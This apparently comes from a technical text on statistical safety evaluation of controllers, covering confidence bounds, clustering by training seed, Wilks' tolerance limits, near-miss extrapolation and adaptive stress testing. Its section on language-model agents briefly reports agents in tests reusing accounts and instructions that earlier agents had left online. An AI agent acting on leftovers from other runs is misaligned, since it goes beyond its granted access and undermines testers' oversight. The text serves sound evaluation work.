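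Comparing the two percentages shows how strongly the outcomes cluster by controller. For CPO on the quadrotor, 70.0 and 83.3 percent are exactly what would result if seven controllers were safe in every run and three in none. Dropping the two best and two worst controllers leaves five safe ones and one unsafe one, and 5/6 is 83.3 percent. The figures for SAC-Lagrangian on the vehicle fit three controllers that were always safe and seven that never were, since the same trimming gives 1/6, or 16.7 percent. Other splits could produce the same averages, but if these splits are right, ρ is 1 and 10,000 runs provide only as much information as ten. The lowest rate for an individual controller would then be zero in both cases, and a developer who trained a single CPO controller for the quadrotor would have had a 70 percent chance of seeing 1,000 clean runs and concluding that the method was safe.

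The quadrotor controllers trained with a large penalty were safe in 99.9 percent of runs, which after rounding means between 5 and 15 runs had a violation. If each of the ten controllers had violated the constraint once, the interquartile mean would also have been 99.9 percent. The reported interquartile mean was 100 percent, which implies that most of the violations came from a few controllers. If there were ten violations, all by one controller, its violation rate was 1 percent, ten times the average. The worst violation was only 4 mm above the ceiling, but a reader who saw only the interquartile mean would not know there were any violations. Researchers should report the lowest safety rate of any controller alongside the average.

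The same large penalty produced 10,000 runs without a violation on the vehicle task. The test runs alone therefore can't show whether it or the new method is safer there, because all ten controllers from each method had no violations. The new method followed the path more closely, with a typical sideways error of 0.53 m against 1.11 m, and it also has a theorem about safety. Much of its safety comes from a final layer that replaces unsafe actions. When the researchers removed that layer from the trained quadrotor controllers, none of the runs were safe. Adding it only after training made all the runs safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger.

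Many papers report fewer than ten trainings, and training takes a lot of computing time. One quadrotor controller took about 13 hours to train on a single graphics processor. At that rate, the 299 trainings needed for a bound of 1 percent would take more than five months on the same processor.

### From 20 test runs to 200

Two papers from 2026 show how a conclusion about a training method can change when the same researchers test it more thoroughly. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) proposed using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to warn a learning controller of danger. During training, CLIP compares simulator images with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gave a much more sceptical account.

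Both papers compare controllers trained with the CLIP signal to controllers trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adjustable penalty on cost. The cost is mostly the number of time steps in which the vehicle touches something or leaves the road. A run counts as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget.

In the Bullet Safety-Gym test environment, a car must reach a goal without touching eight puddles or a moving box. In June, Tetteh and Fleming tested each controller in 20 runs and reported "directionally consistent transfer" of the safety benefit. In September, they tested six controllers per method in 200 runs each. The standard method had 158 catastrophes in 1,200 runs and the CLIP method had 152. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.1 percentage points in favour of CLIP to 1.9 points against it, so they detected no improvement.

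Twenty runs are too few to measure a difference of this size. If a controller has a catastrophe in 13 percent of runs, the rate observed in 20 runs will typically be off by 7.5 percentage points by chance, and the rate in 200 runs by 2.4 points. With six controllers per method and 20 runs per controller, the observed rates of two equally safe methods would still typically differ by about 4 points.

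The changes were even larger in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Tetteh and Fleming report an earlier evaluation alongside their final one. In the earlier evaluation, the figure for medium traffic fell from 41 to 26 percent, and in June they had presented this result as their main evidence that the method generalises.

| Traffic | Earlier catastrophe rate, standard → CLIP | Final rate, standard → CLIP | 95% interval for the final difference, in points |
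|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.0% → 35.0% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 41.0% → 26.0% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Dense | 28.3% → 26.7% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

In the final evaluation, the improvement in medium traffic disappeared and a new one appeared in dense traffic. The two evaluations differed in more than the number of runs. The earlier one used 20 runs per controller, random traffic and a single simulator that kept some of its state between runs, so the runs were not independent. The final one used 50 runs per controller, fixed traffic and a new simulator for each run. It also tested different trained controllers, with ten per method in dense traffic instead of three. Tetteh and Fleming therefore do not attribute the changes to a single cause.

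The two papers also treat clustering differently. The June paper gave the sample size for medium traffic as 100 runs, although these came from only five controllers per method. The September paper computed its intervals by resampling whole controllers, each with all its runs, so the intervals reflect how much controllers from different training seeds vary. This cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of controllers with failures and, like the ordinary bootstrap, is useless when there are no failures.

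Their results for individual controllers allow an estimate of ρ. In dense traffic, the ten controllers trained by the standard method had catastrophe rates between 14 and 60 percent. With 50 runs each, this spread corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06 and a design effect of 3.8, so the 500 runs give about as much information as 130 independent runs. A value of ρ measured on one task can be wrong for another. On Bullet, the standard method's controllers differed by no more than chance would produce, so clustering lost almost no information.

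Tetteh and Fleming also repeated the training of the CLIP method with the same settings. The overall catastrophe rates changed by 7 to 8 points in every traffic setting. In dense traffic, they changed by 11.5 points on the four training seeds that the two sets shared. The method's improvement in dense traffic was 12.2 points, hardly larger than that change. They conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but its size is imprecise. Part of the improvement may also come from driving less. In 28.6 percent of the CLIP method's runs, the car had no cost but made very little progress, compared with 5.2 percent for the standard method.

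The June paper's central idea, that CLIP's danger score rises before a collision, also failed a larger test. The paper illustrated this idea with a single run in which the score rose several steps before contact. In September, Tetteh and Fleming examined 180 runs for each of two methods on the same racing track. They measured how often a step shortly before contact had a higher score than a step with no contact soon after it. A value of 0.5 would mean the score gave no warning. Across four CLIP signals, several time horizons and two ways of scaling the scores, all 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before contact.

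Their June claim that the racing controller combined low cost with substantial reward failed for a different reason. The reward included a bonus from CLIP itself. Reward averaged 31.8 during training, but without the bonus the finished controllers earned 0.06. In 1,000 test runs of six methods, no car completed the first of the track's seven stages. More runs would not have exposed this problem if the researchers had kept counting the bonus.

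### Drawing the scenarios

The declared scenario distribution should be precise enough for another engineer to draw new scenarios from it, so it has to specify the probability of each condition and which scenarios the developer discards.

Discarding scenarios can greatly change a percentage. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies image classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and ignore some of them. If the system ignores nine copies out of ten and 90 percent of the rest receive one label, only 9 percent of all the copies were both kept and given that label. Treating the 90 percent as a share of all copies can produce a false guarantee. Similarly, a shuttle developer who discards every run with a simulator error can make a claim only about runs without errors. If those errors tend to happen when two objects touch,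 the developer may have discarded the runs that contained violations.

Some exclusions are legitimate. In the September study by Tetteh and Fleming, the saved file for one racing controller contained only its initial, untrained network. Including that controller raised its group's catastrophe rate from 6.0 to 20.7 percent. They excluded it because of the faulty file, which anyone could have found before testing the controller, and reported both rates, so readers can judge the decision.

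Even with a good procedure, a random sample may contain few examples of an important situation. If 5 percent of the shuttle's trips pass a school at closing time, a random sample of 300 trips could easily include as few as 8 of them or as many as 22. A stratified sample fixes the numbers at 15 school trips and 285 others. If none of the 300 runs has a violation, the upper bound of 1.0 percent still holds for the whole distribution, because for a given overall violation probability, a record without violations is most likely when both kinds of trip have the same probability. But the 15 school runs give an upper bound of only 18 percent for school trips.

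The developer can add 285 school trips to bring that bound down to 1.0 percent, but has to report them separately or weight the results by each kind of trip's share of all trips. Suppose the shuttle violates its constraint on 10 percent of school trips and 0.2 percent of others. The true overall rate is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.69 percent. If the developer tested equal numbers of both kinds and pooled the runs, they would get about 5.1 percent.

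### Keeping test scenarios out of training

A controller may do well in a test scenario because its training included that scenario, or because an engineer adjusted the controller after watching it fail there. The developer should therefore draw the test scenarios separately and not use them until the controller is final. If the developer changes the controller in response to the test, the new version should be tested on new scenarios.

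Different seeds do not guarantee different scenarios. In June, Tetteh and Fleming described their MetaDrive tests as held out from training. They had noticed that the default pool of 100 scenarios made the test and training sets overlap, and they reported using a pool of 10,000 to prevent this. Their test seeds started at 10,000. In September, they explained that the evaluation procedure divides the seed by the pool size and uses the remainder, so seed 10,000 produces scenario 0 and seed 10,001 produces scenario 1. All the test scenarios were therefore in the training pool. Nobody had recorded which scenarios the training used, so the extent of the overlap is unknown, and Tetteh and Fleming now describe the results as performance on familiar scenarios. Developers can catch this mistake by comparing the generated streets and starting positions instead of the seeds.

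Fixing the list of evaluation seeds before testing also prevents the developer from quietly replacing an inconvenient run. If the developer specifies 256 seeds, each seed draws a new scenario, and no run violates a constraint, the upper bound on the violation probability is 1.2 percent. Fifty runs with one seed and one layout do not support any such bound.

With some planners, fixing the seed also hides the planner's range of behaviour. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) describes robot planners that learn several routes to the same goal, such as above, below or between obstacles. In standard versions, random numbers determine which route the planner produces. Suppose one seed in ten produces a route that hits a new obstacle. A developer who picks one seed and runs it 50 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing that route. With 50 independently drawn seeds, the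 chance falls to 0.5 percent.

### When to stop and which controller to test

Restarting the count after every violation has the same effect as discarding whole batches. A shuttle with a violation probability of 1 percent needs about 1,900 runs on average to complete 299 clean runs in a row, and one with a probability of 2 percent needs about 21,000. A fast simulator could complete either number in an afternoon. The developer should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Stopping early is harmless if the shuttle has already failed, for example after the first violation in a test that allows none.

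A developer can keep the option of extending the test by splitting the 5 percent error between two stages. Suppose the developer wants to show that a shuttle's violation probability is below 1 percent and allots 2.5 percent error to each stage. The shuttle passes at the first stage if it completes 368 runs without a violation. If it does not, the developer continues to 555 runs in total, and the shuttle passes if no more than one contains a violation. A shuttle whose violation probability is 1 percent or more then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing over both stages. Passing at the first stage takes 69 more violation-free runs than the simple test requires.

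Training programs usually save many checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. Releasing the best of 20 checkpoints favours lucky results, just as choosing the best of 20 settings does, and the bound for a single controller does not account for this choice.

Khilji and colleagues solve the same problem for image labels by drawing two batches of noisy copies. They use the first batch to choose which label to examine and a fresh second batch to compute the bounds for that label. The shuttle's developer can likewise use one set of scenarios to choose a checkpoint and test only that checkpoint on another set. If the checkpoint completes 300 new runs without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate is 1.0 percent.

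Khilji and colleagues also mention a single-batch version that computes bounds for every label before choosing one. For the shuttle, this means dividing the 5 percent error equally among the 20 checkpoints, or 0.25 percent each. A checkpoint with 300 clean runs then has an upper bound of 1 − 0.0025^(1/300), or 2.0 percent. This avoids the second set of runs but doubles the bound. A simpler policy is to decide before training to test only the last checkpoint, as Tetteh and Fleming did in September for their main comparison.

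### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A typical constraint is that the agent must never delete files outside its own folder. The controller under test is the model together with its instructions, tools and settings, and changing any of these creates a new controller. A company usually trains only one final version of a large model, so its tests support claims about that version but provide little evidence about what another training run would produce.

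The scenario is the task plus everything the agent can find while doing it, including files, websites and messages from other people. The evaluation seed controls the random choice of words, so the same agent may act differently on the same task when the seed changes. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks and runs each 20 times without a violation. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the violation rate. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 2,000 runs provide as much information as about 190 independent runs. Counting each task only once gives n = 100 and an upper bound of 3.0 percent.

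The tasks may also form clusters. If the tester made 20 tasks from each of five templates by changing names and file sizes, the agent may treat all 20 tasks from a template alike. The cautious sample size is then five, which gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the violation rate. Writing more templates would add much more information than running each task more often.

Agents can also make runs depend on one another. In the AISI tests, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Testers can restore files, accounts and the agent's memory before each run, much as Tetteh and Fleming started a new simulator each time. They cannot restore the live internet, so tests that use it need close checks for traces of earlier runs.

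Using the test tasks to choose the best of 20 sets of instructions has the same effect as using them to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, and testing on new tasks solves both problems. Tasks published online may already be in the model's training data. If the finished product automatically retries a task after an error, one run has to include every attempt, because files the agent deleted in a failed attempt are still gone when the next one succeeds.

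## Bounding the margin itself from a limited number of runs

A count of violations does not distinguish a run that clears the limit by 3 m from one that clears it by 1 cm. Suppose the shuttle completes 59 newly drawn trips without a violation, and its smallest margin is 0.25 m. From the count alone, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of trips contain a violation. With the recorded margins, the developer can make the stronger claim, also with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of trips have a margin above 0.25 m. If the smallest margin had been 0.01 m, the count would have been the same, but the second claim would have been much weaker.

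### Wilks' rule

The 0.25 m in this claim is a tolerance limit. The method for finding such a limit goes back to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks.

Let q be the unknown margin that exactly 5 percent of trips fall below, so each trip has a 95 percent chance of staying above it. If the trips are independent, the chance that all 59 stay above q is 0.95^59, or about 0.0485, so the chance that at least one falls below q is more than 95 percent. When one does, the smallest recorded margin is also below q, so at least 95 percent of all trips stay above that smallest margin. With 58 trips, the chance that all of them stay above q is 0.051, which is slightly over the 5 percent limit, so 59 is the minimum.

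The argument works for any distribution of margins, and the developer doesn't have to choose 0.25 m in advance. But it doesn't cover the other 5 percent of trips, which may have margins of 0.2 m or may all be violations. A shuttle that makes 100 trips a day could have five violations a day and still meet the claim.

To raise the share from 95 to 99 percent, the developer needs 299 trips, as many as it takes to show a violation probability below 1 percent. The smallest of 299 margins will usually be lower than the smallest of 59, so the claim covers a larger share of trips but sets a lower minimum margin.

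One freak trip can determine the whole result, so the developer may prefer to use the second-smallest margin or a later one. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general rule. The k-th smallest of n margins is a valid limit for 95 percent of trips if the chance that k or more of n trips fall below q is at least 95 percent:

Σ C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ 0.95, summing over j from k to n

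The minimum numbers of runs are:

| Share of runs above the limit | Smallest margin | Second-smallest | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

The calculation is the same as for a test that allows one violation, with q in place of the constraint boundary, so that test also requires 473 runs. As with that test, the developer has to choose the column before seeing the results.

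The table also covers separate limits for several constraints. Suppose the developer wants one limit in metres for pedestrians and another in metres per second for speed, such that at least 95 percent of trips stay above both. The worst trip for pedestrians and the worst trip for speed may be different, so the two limits can depend on two extreme runs instead of one. Setting two limits therefore requires 93 runs, three limits require 124, and four require 153. The combined margin m requires only 59 because it is a single number per run.

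Checking each constraint separately with the smaller number of runs can give a false pass. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, simulated 100 runs with two correlated outputs. Each output left its permitted range once, in different runs. Considered separately, each output's chance of staying in range had a lower bound of 95.3 percent, which met a 95 percent requirement. But two of the 100 runs had broken a limit, so the lower bound on the chance of both outputs staying in range was only 93.8 percent.

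### Fifty-nine simulated reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers apply the same rule to the highest result instead of the lowest, because they are usually concerned about a temperature that is too high. They simulate a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, and compare the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing with a limit that is typically 1,200 °C. According to Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, the practice arose after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began in 1989 to accept realistic models instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, provided the analyst accounts for their uncertainty. The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the model repeatedly and reports an upper limit, commonly one that 95% of possible results stay below, with 95% confidence. The highest of 59 results meets this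 "95/95" standard.

According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German safety institute GRS introduced the rule to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Its main attraction was the small number of runs it required. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains that a full random simulation took too many runs to be practical, at least historically, with the complex programs that model these accidents. The requirement of 59 runs also doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so a model with 46 needs no more runs than a model with one.

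Yu and colleagues had exactly 46 in their study of a pipe break 3 to 8 inches wide. They simulated 59 accidents for each of three combinations of working emergency pumps, 177 in total. They used Latin hypercube sampling to spread the inputs evenly over their ranges, so the runs were not strictly independent and 0.95^59 does not exactly apply. This matters little because they used the runs mainly to find the most influential inputs.

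They then ran a smaller, planned set of simulations to estimate the chance of staying below a temperature limit, which they had lowered to 600 °C because their model was too coarse to capture local hot spots. With only the low-pressure pumps working, that chance was 0.8333. This combination accounts for 0.12 percent of cases, so the overall chance was 0.9998. Alongside the chance of staying below the limit, they report the probability-weighted average margin of the runs that did. The fourth decimal place should be treated with caution, because the 0.8333 rests on 72 simulations that used only six combinations of the main physical inputs, and it has no confidence bound.

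### What the critics object to

Pál and Makai object that the 95/95 result is not repeatable. If a regulator repeats the 59 runs, there is an even chance that the new maximum will be higher than the old one. Likewise, a second batch of 59 shuttle trips has an even chance of producing a smallest margin below 0.25 m. If it does, a developer who presented 0.25 m as a property of the shuttle will have to explain the lower value.

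To show how much the maximum can vary, Pál and Makai drew 1,000 batches of 59 values from a known, skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was about 28. The batch maxima ranged from 22 to 132, and 940 of them were above the percentile, close to the 952 that theory predicts. The rule therefore worked about as often as it should, even though one analyst could have reported a maximum six times as high as another's. That sixfold range is a more serious problem than the even chance that a second batch will have a higher maximum. The even chance is a weak objection by itself because, as Pál and Makai acknowledge, it applies to any continuous quantity, so the second of two averages would also be equally likely to be higher or lower.

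They also point out that "95/95" is only one way to describe 59 runs. The maximum of those runs is also an upper limit for 98% of results with 70% confidence. The data give no reason to prefer either pair, so analysts have to choose one beforehand and explain why.

Their most instructive test is a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which (1 percent) violate a limit. They drew states at random and recorded the worst violation in each batch, repeating this 100 times for each batch size:

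| Runs per batch | Batches that found no violation | Batches that found one of the three worst states |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 55 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| 90 | 45 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| 458 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

They write that in the 55 clean batches an analyst would falsely conclude that the device is safe. Wilks' rule doesn't support that conclusion. It establishes only that at least 95 percent of states are no worse than the worst one found, which is consistent with 1 percent of states being unsafe. The chance that 59 draws all miss that 1 percent is 0.99^59, or 55 percent, so the result matches the formula. The experiment is still a good warning, because a reader who sees "95/95" and no violations could easily conclude that the device is safe.

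Pál and Makai recommend an alternative they call the sign test. The analyst counts the runs in which every output stays within its limit and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count. The test handles several outputs without extra runs but ignores how close each run came to the limit. A developer who has recorded the margins can report both results from the same runs.

*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, from Idaho National Laboratory, found that Wilks' rule overestimates the 95th percentile on average, which is the cautious direction. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the rule on a normal distribution, whose exact 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 runs averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, which is 41 percent too far and close to the 99th percentile. The fourth-highest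 of 153 runs averaged 1.989, or 21 percent too far. They consider that error acceptable and recommend 153 runs.

If the shuttle's margins had a mean of 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, 95 percent of trips would stay above 0.68 m. The smallest of 59 margins would average 0.34 m, and the fourth-smallest of 153 would average 0.51 m. After only 59 trips, a safe shuttle can therefore look considerably worse than it is.

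This excess caution comes partly from having to pick a whole-numbered position in the list. With 92 runs, the second-smallest margin narrowly misses the 95 percent confidence requirement, so the developer must use the smallest, which gives 99.1 percent confidence.

### What the defenders reply

Porter, in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation, and discusses when an analyst should use a higher rank than the most extreme result. Higher ranks answer much of the repeatability objection, because the fourth-smallest margin in 153 runs varies less between batches than the smallest in 59. An earlier paper, *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, states that after 100 runs, later results may fall outside the range already seen, but with 95% confidence no more than 4.7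 percent of them will.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the regulator wants. Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics in best-estimate plus uncertainty nuclear safety*, trace the debate to what number "high level of probability" in the US rule should mean and how to treat several outputs together. Defenders of the 59-run rule are right that 59 runs are enough to establish its stated guarantee. Whether 95 percent is enough depends on how often the accident or the trip happens. A reactor analysis starts from a rare accident, so 5 percent of such accidents may be a very small number, but the shuttle makes trips every day, so 5 percent of them is far too many.

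### When the limit is uncertain too

So far the limit has been a fixed number, but some limits vary. For example, the force that damages a cable differs from one cable to the next. *Quantifying Safety Margin Using the Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC)* (2015) examines a method from Idaho National Laboratory that assigns one probability distribution to the load on a system and another to its capacity, then calculates the probability that the load equals or exceeds the capacity.

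Take an invented robot arm that presses on cables. Its peak force per run is normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 N and a standard deviation of 0.3 N. The force that damages a cable is also normal, with a mean of 5.0 N and a standard deviation of 0.4 N. If the two are independent, capacity minus load is normal too:

mean = 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 N

standard deviation = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 N

Damage occurs when this difference is zero or less. Zero is 3 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of damage is 0.00135, or about one run in 740. An engineer who treated 5.0 N as exact would calculate the same average margin of 1.5 N, but would divide it by 0.3 N, get 5 standard deviations, and report a probability of one run in 3.5 million.

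This calculation also assumes that load and capacity are independent. They might not be, since cold could make the cables both stiffer, so that the arm presses harder, and more brittle. With a correlation of −0.5 between load and capacity, the standard deviation of their difference rises to 0.61 N, and the probability that load exceeds capacity rises to 0.7 percent, five times as high as under independence.

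The engineer can avoid assuming that the load is normally distributed by simulating the arm with a randomly drawn cable strength in each run and counting the runs with damage. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to that count, but showing that damage is rarer than one run in 740 takes about 2,200 runs without any. Earlier pilot studies largely neglected this statistical uncertainty, so the RISMC paper proposes two ways to put a confidence interval around the failure probability.

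### Bounds on averages and on the worst runs

Wilks' rule bounds one point of the distribution. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) collects bounds for four quantities. The bounds hold for any distribution and any finite number of runs. Each run is assigned a cost, and higher costs are worse. For the shuttle, the cost could be the margin with its sign reversed.

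The value at risk at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed. Its upper bound is the k-th smallest recorded cost, where k depends on the number of runs n, the level τ and the permitted error rate δ. This bound exists only if n is at least ln δ / ln τ. For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 runs, the same number as in Wilks' rule, which is a special case of this bound. The bound on the failure probability is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

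The expected cost is harder to bound. A very costly run that happens once in a million trips could raise the average substantially and still be missing from the data. Vincent and colleagues therefore require a known ceiling on the cost. The bound discards a share ε of the runs, starting with the best, and replaces them with runs at the ceiling:

ε = √(−ln δ / (2n))

The shuttle's distance from a pedestrian can't be less than zero, so its margin can't be less than −2.0 m. With 100 trips and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122. If the worst 87.8 percent of recorded trips have an average margin of 1.4 m, the lower bound on the mean margin is 0.122 × (−2.0) + 0.878 × 1.4, or about 0.98 m.

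The conditional value at risk of the margin is its average over the worst runs, for example the worst 5 percent. It measures how bad those runs are, which Wilks' rule does not, but bounding it takes many runs. The share ε that the bound replaces with the worst possible margin, here −2.0 m, comes out of only 5 percent of the distribution, so the developer needs at least 600 runs before the bound rises above −2.0 m. With 15,000 runs, ε is 0.01, a fifth of the worst 5 percent. If the worst 4 percent of recorded trips have an average margin of 0.3 m, the lower bound for the worst 5 percent is 0.2 × (−2.0) + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.16 m, so even 15,000 trips without a violation would not prove that the worst 5 percent have a positive margin on average.

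Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They computed each bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 runs and compared it with a value estimated from 10,000 runs. All four bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were tight, while the other two were somewhat loose. However, the guarantee was modest, with 80% confidence (δ = 0.2) and τ = 0.7.

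They also tested a pass-or-fail rule on 20 sequences of random actions for a four-legged robot. A sequence was acceptable if the robot's body stayed at a permitted height in at least 70 percent of runs. With 10 runs per test, the rule passes a sequence that fails at most once. As predicted, it passed unacceptable sequences less than 20 percent of the time.

Choosing the best of several controllers weakens these guarantees too, as it does with checkpoints. In the worst case, which Vincent and colleagues illustrate with identical controllers, the best bound holds only if all the bounds do. With 20 controllers and a 95 percent bound for each, that has a probability of 0.95^20, or 36 percent. The remedy is to give each bound a smaller error rate:

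1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

Here m is the number of controllers. For 20 controllers and an overall error of 5 percent, each bound may have an error of 0.26 percent. A tolerance limit for 95 percent of trips then needs 117 runs per controller instead of 59. If all the controllers face the same scenarios, their results are not independent, and the developer should divide the error equally, as with the checkpoints, which also gives 117 runs.

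An experiment on this point used a simulated robot hand with 20 movable joints that had to turn over an egg of uncertain density and friction. Twenty planned sequences of movements were each run 30 times, and the sequence with the lowest bound on its cost was selected. Over 500 repetitions of the experiment, the uncorrected bound held less often than the guaranteed 80 percent of the time, while the corrected bound held at least that often.

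### Extrapolating from near misses

All these methods need many runs to be informative about rare violations, because they use only the outcomes that occurred. Near misses are more common, so it is natural to try to learn from them. *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) takes a first step in this direction with simulated agents that must keep apart. It records the smallest margin in each of 50 runs, divides it by the largest margin seen, and counts the runs below 0.1. However, it bounds only the probability of such a low-margin run, using a general inequality that is looser than necessary for simple counts. If none of the 50 runs is below 0.1, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 14 percent at 90% confidence, whereas the exact rule gives 4.5 percent.

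Extreme value theory goes further and estimates how often a near miss would become a violation. Morreale, in *Best Estimate Methods for Safety Analysis and Trip Assessment*, lists it beside random simulation and Wilks' method as a tool for nuclear analysis. The developer chooses a threshold above the constraint boundary, say a margin of 0.5 m, and measures how far each near miss falls below it. A mathematical theorem says that for a wide class of distributions, if the threshold is far enough into the tail, these shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a shortfall exceeds y is then:

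(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the shortfalls typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means very large shortfalls are more common than when ξ is 0, and a negative ξ means no shortfall can exceed σ/|ξ|.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trips are near misses, with a margin below 0.5 m, and none is a violation. The near misses fall short of 0.5 m by an average of 0.1 m, and a violation requires a shortfall of more than 0.5 m. With ξ = 0 and σ = 0.1 m, the chance that a near miss is that severe is e^(−5), or 0.67 percent. Since 5 percent of trips are near misses, the estimated violation probability is 0.034 percent, about one trip in 3,000. Using only the fact that no violations occurred in 1,000 trips gives an upper bound of 0.30 percent, and lowering that bound to 0.034 percent would take almost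 9,000 trips without a violation.

The saving depends heavily on ξ. Each of these curves has the same average shortfall of 0.1 m:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a violation | Estimated violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.23% | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 1 in 1,000 |

With 50 near misses, the standard error of an estimated ξ near zero is about 0.14, so the data cannot reliably distinguish these rows. A developer who reports only the best estimate could claim anything from one violation in 1,000 trips to none ever, depending on luck. To report the result honestly, the developer would give an upper bound that allows for uncertainty in ξ, σ and the number of near misses, but this would use up much of the saving.

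A confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the tail assumption is wrong. That assumption is that violations are more severe versions of the near misses in the data. If the shuttle's near misses all come from braking slightly late, their shortfalls cannot be used to estimate the risk from trips on which its sensor fails to detect a pedestrian at all. Suppose such a failure happens once in 2,000 trips and always causes a violation. There is a 61 percent chance that 1,000 trips include no such failure, and the developer would then report one violation in 3,000 trips when the true figure is about one in 1,200.

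The controller can also change the tail. An emergency brake that activates at a margin of 0.3 m may stop most near misses from getting worse, in which case the extrapolation is too pessimistic. On a wet road, hard braking may make the wheels slide, and then the extrapolation is too optimistic.

A developer can look for such problems by repeating the estimate with thresholds of 0.4 m and 0.6 m, since a large change means that at least one threshold is unsuitable. The developer can also compare the fitted curve with the lowest margins in new trips. With ξ = 0, about 2.5 of every 1,000 trips should have a margin below 0.2 m, so ten such trips in 1,000 would be strong evidence against the curve. Neither check can reveal a kind of failure that has not yet occurred in any run.

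## Searching for violations that random runs miss

Random runs are slow to find rare kinds of failure. Estimating a violation probability p from n random runs gives a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). For p = 1 in 100,000, reducing this error to 10 percent takes about 10 million runs, which will contain about 100 violations, give or take 10. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the required number of runs is proportional to 1/p.

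The shuttle's simulator is fast enough for that many runs, but many simulators are slower. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, and each random run took about 47 seconds. At that rate, 10 million runs in sequence would take about 15 years.

A developer can avoid most of these runs by choosing scenarios that are likely to cause violations. An engineer who wants to repair the controller can use any search that finds violations. Someone deciding whether to release it needs to know how often violations happen, so the search must also record how probable each scenario was.

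### Pushing the margin down

The simplest search runs a scenario, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the margin falls, and repeats until the margin is negative. But it may end in a scenario that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by also rewarding probable disturbances.

Warner and colleagues used it on a highway scenario in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The search could only add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The assumed errors followed a bell curve that widens with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 m lengthwise at 50 m. One search works like this:

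1. At each time step, the search program chooses a position error. The planner reacts to the false position, and the simulator computes the next state.
2. The program scores the logarithm of the error's probability density. Compared with no error, an error of one standard deviation costs 0.5 points, two cost 2 points and four cost 8 points.
3. If the truck collides, the run ends with no further penalty. Otherwise, the program loses 5,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre of the closest approach, so a miss by 3 m costs 8,000 points and a miss by 1 m costs 6,000.
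4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the program to prefer errors that led to higher scores, and the next run begins.

The distance penalty gives the program feedback that it is getting closer to a collision long before it causes one. After 1,000 training runs, the program caused a collision in about 95 percent of 300 test runs. Random sampling had caused none in 2,000 runs.

The 95 percent is how often the search succeeds, not how often the truck collides. The 2,000 clean random runs put an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the collision probability under the assumed errors, and the true value could be far lower. The collisions the search found were also very similar, a common weakness called mode collapse, in which a search finds one way to cause a failure and keeps repeating it.

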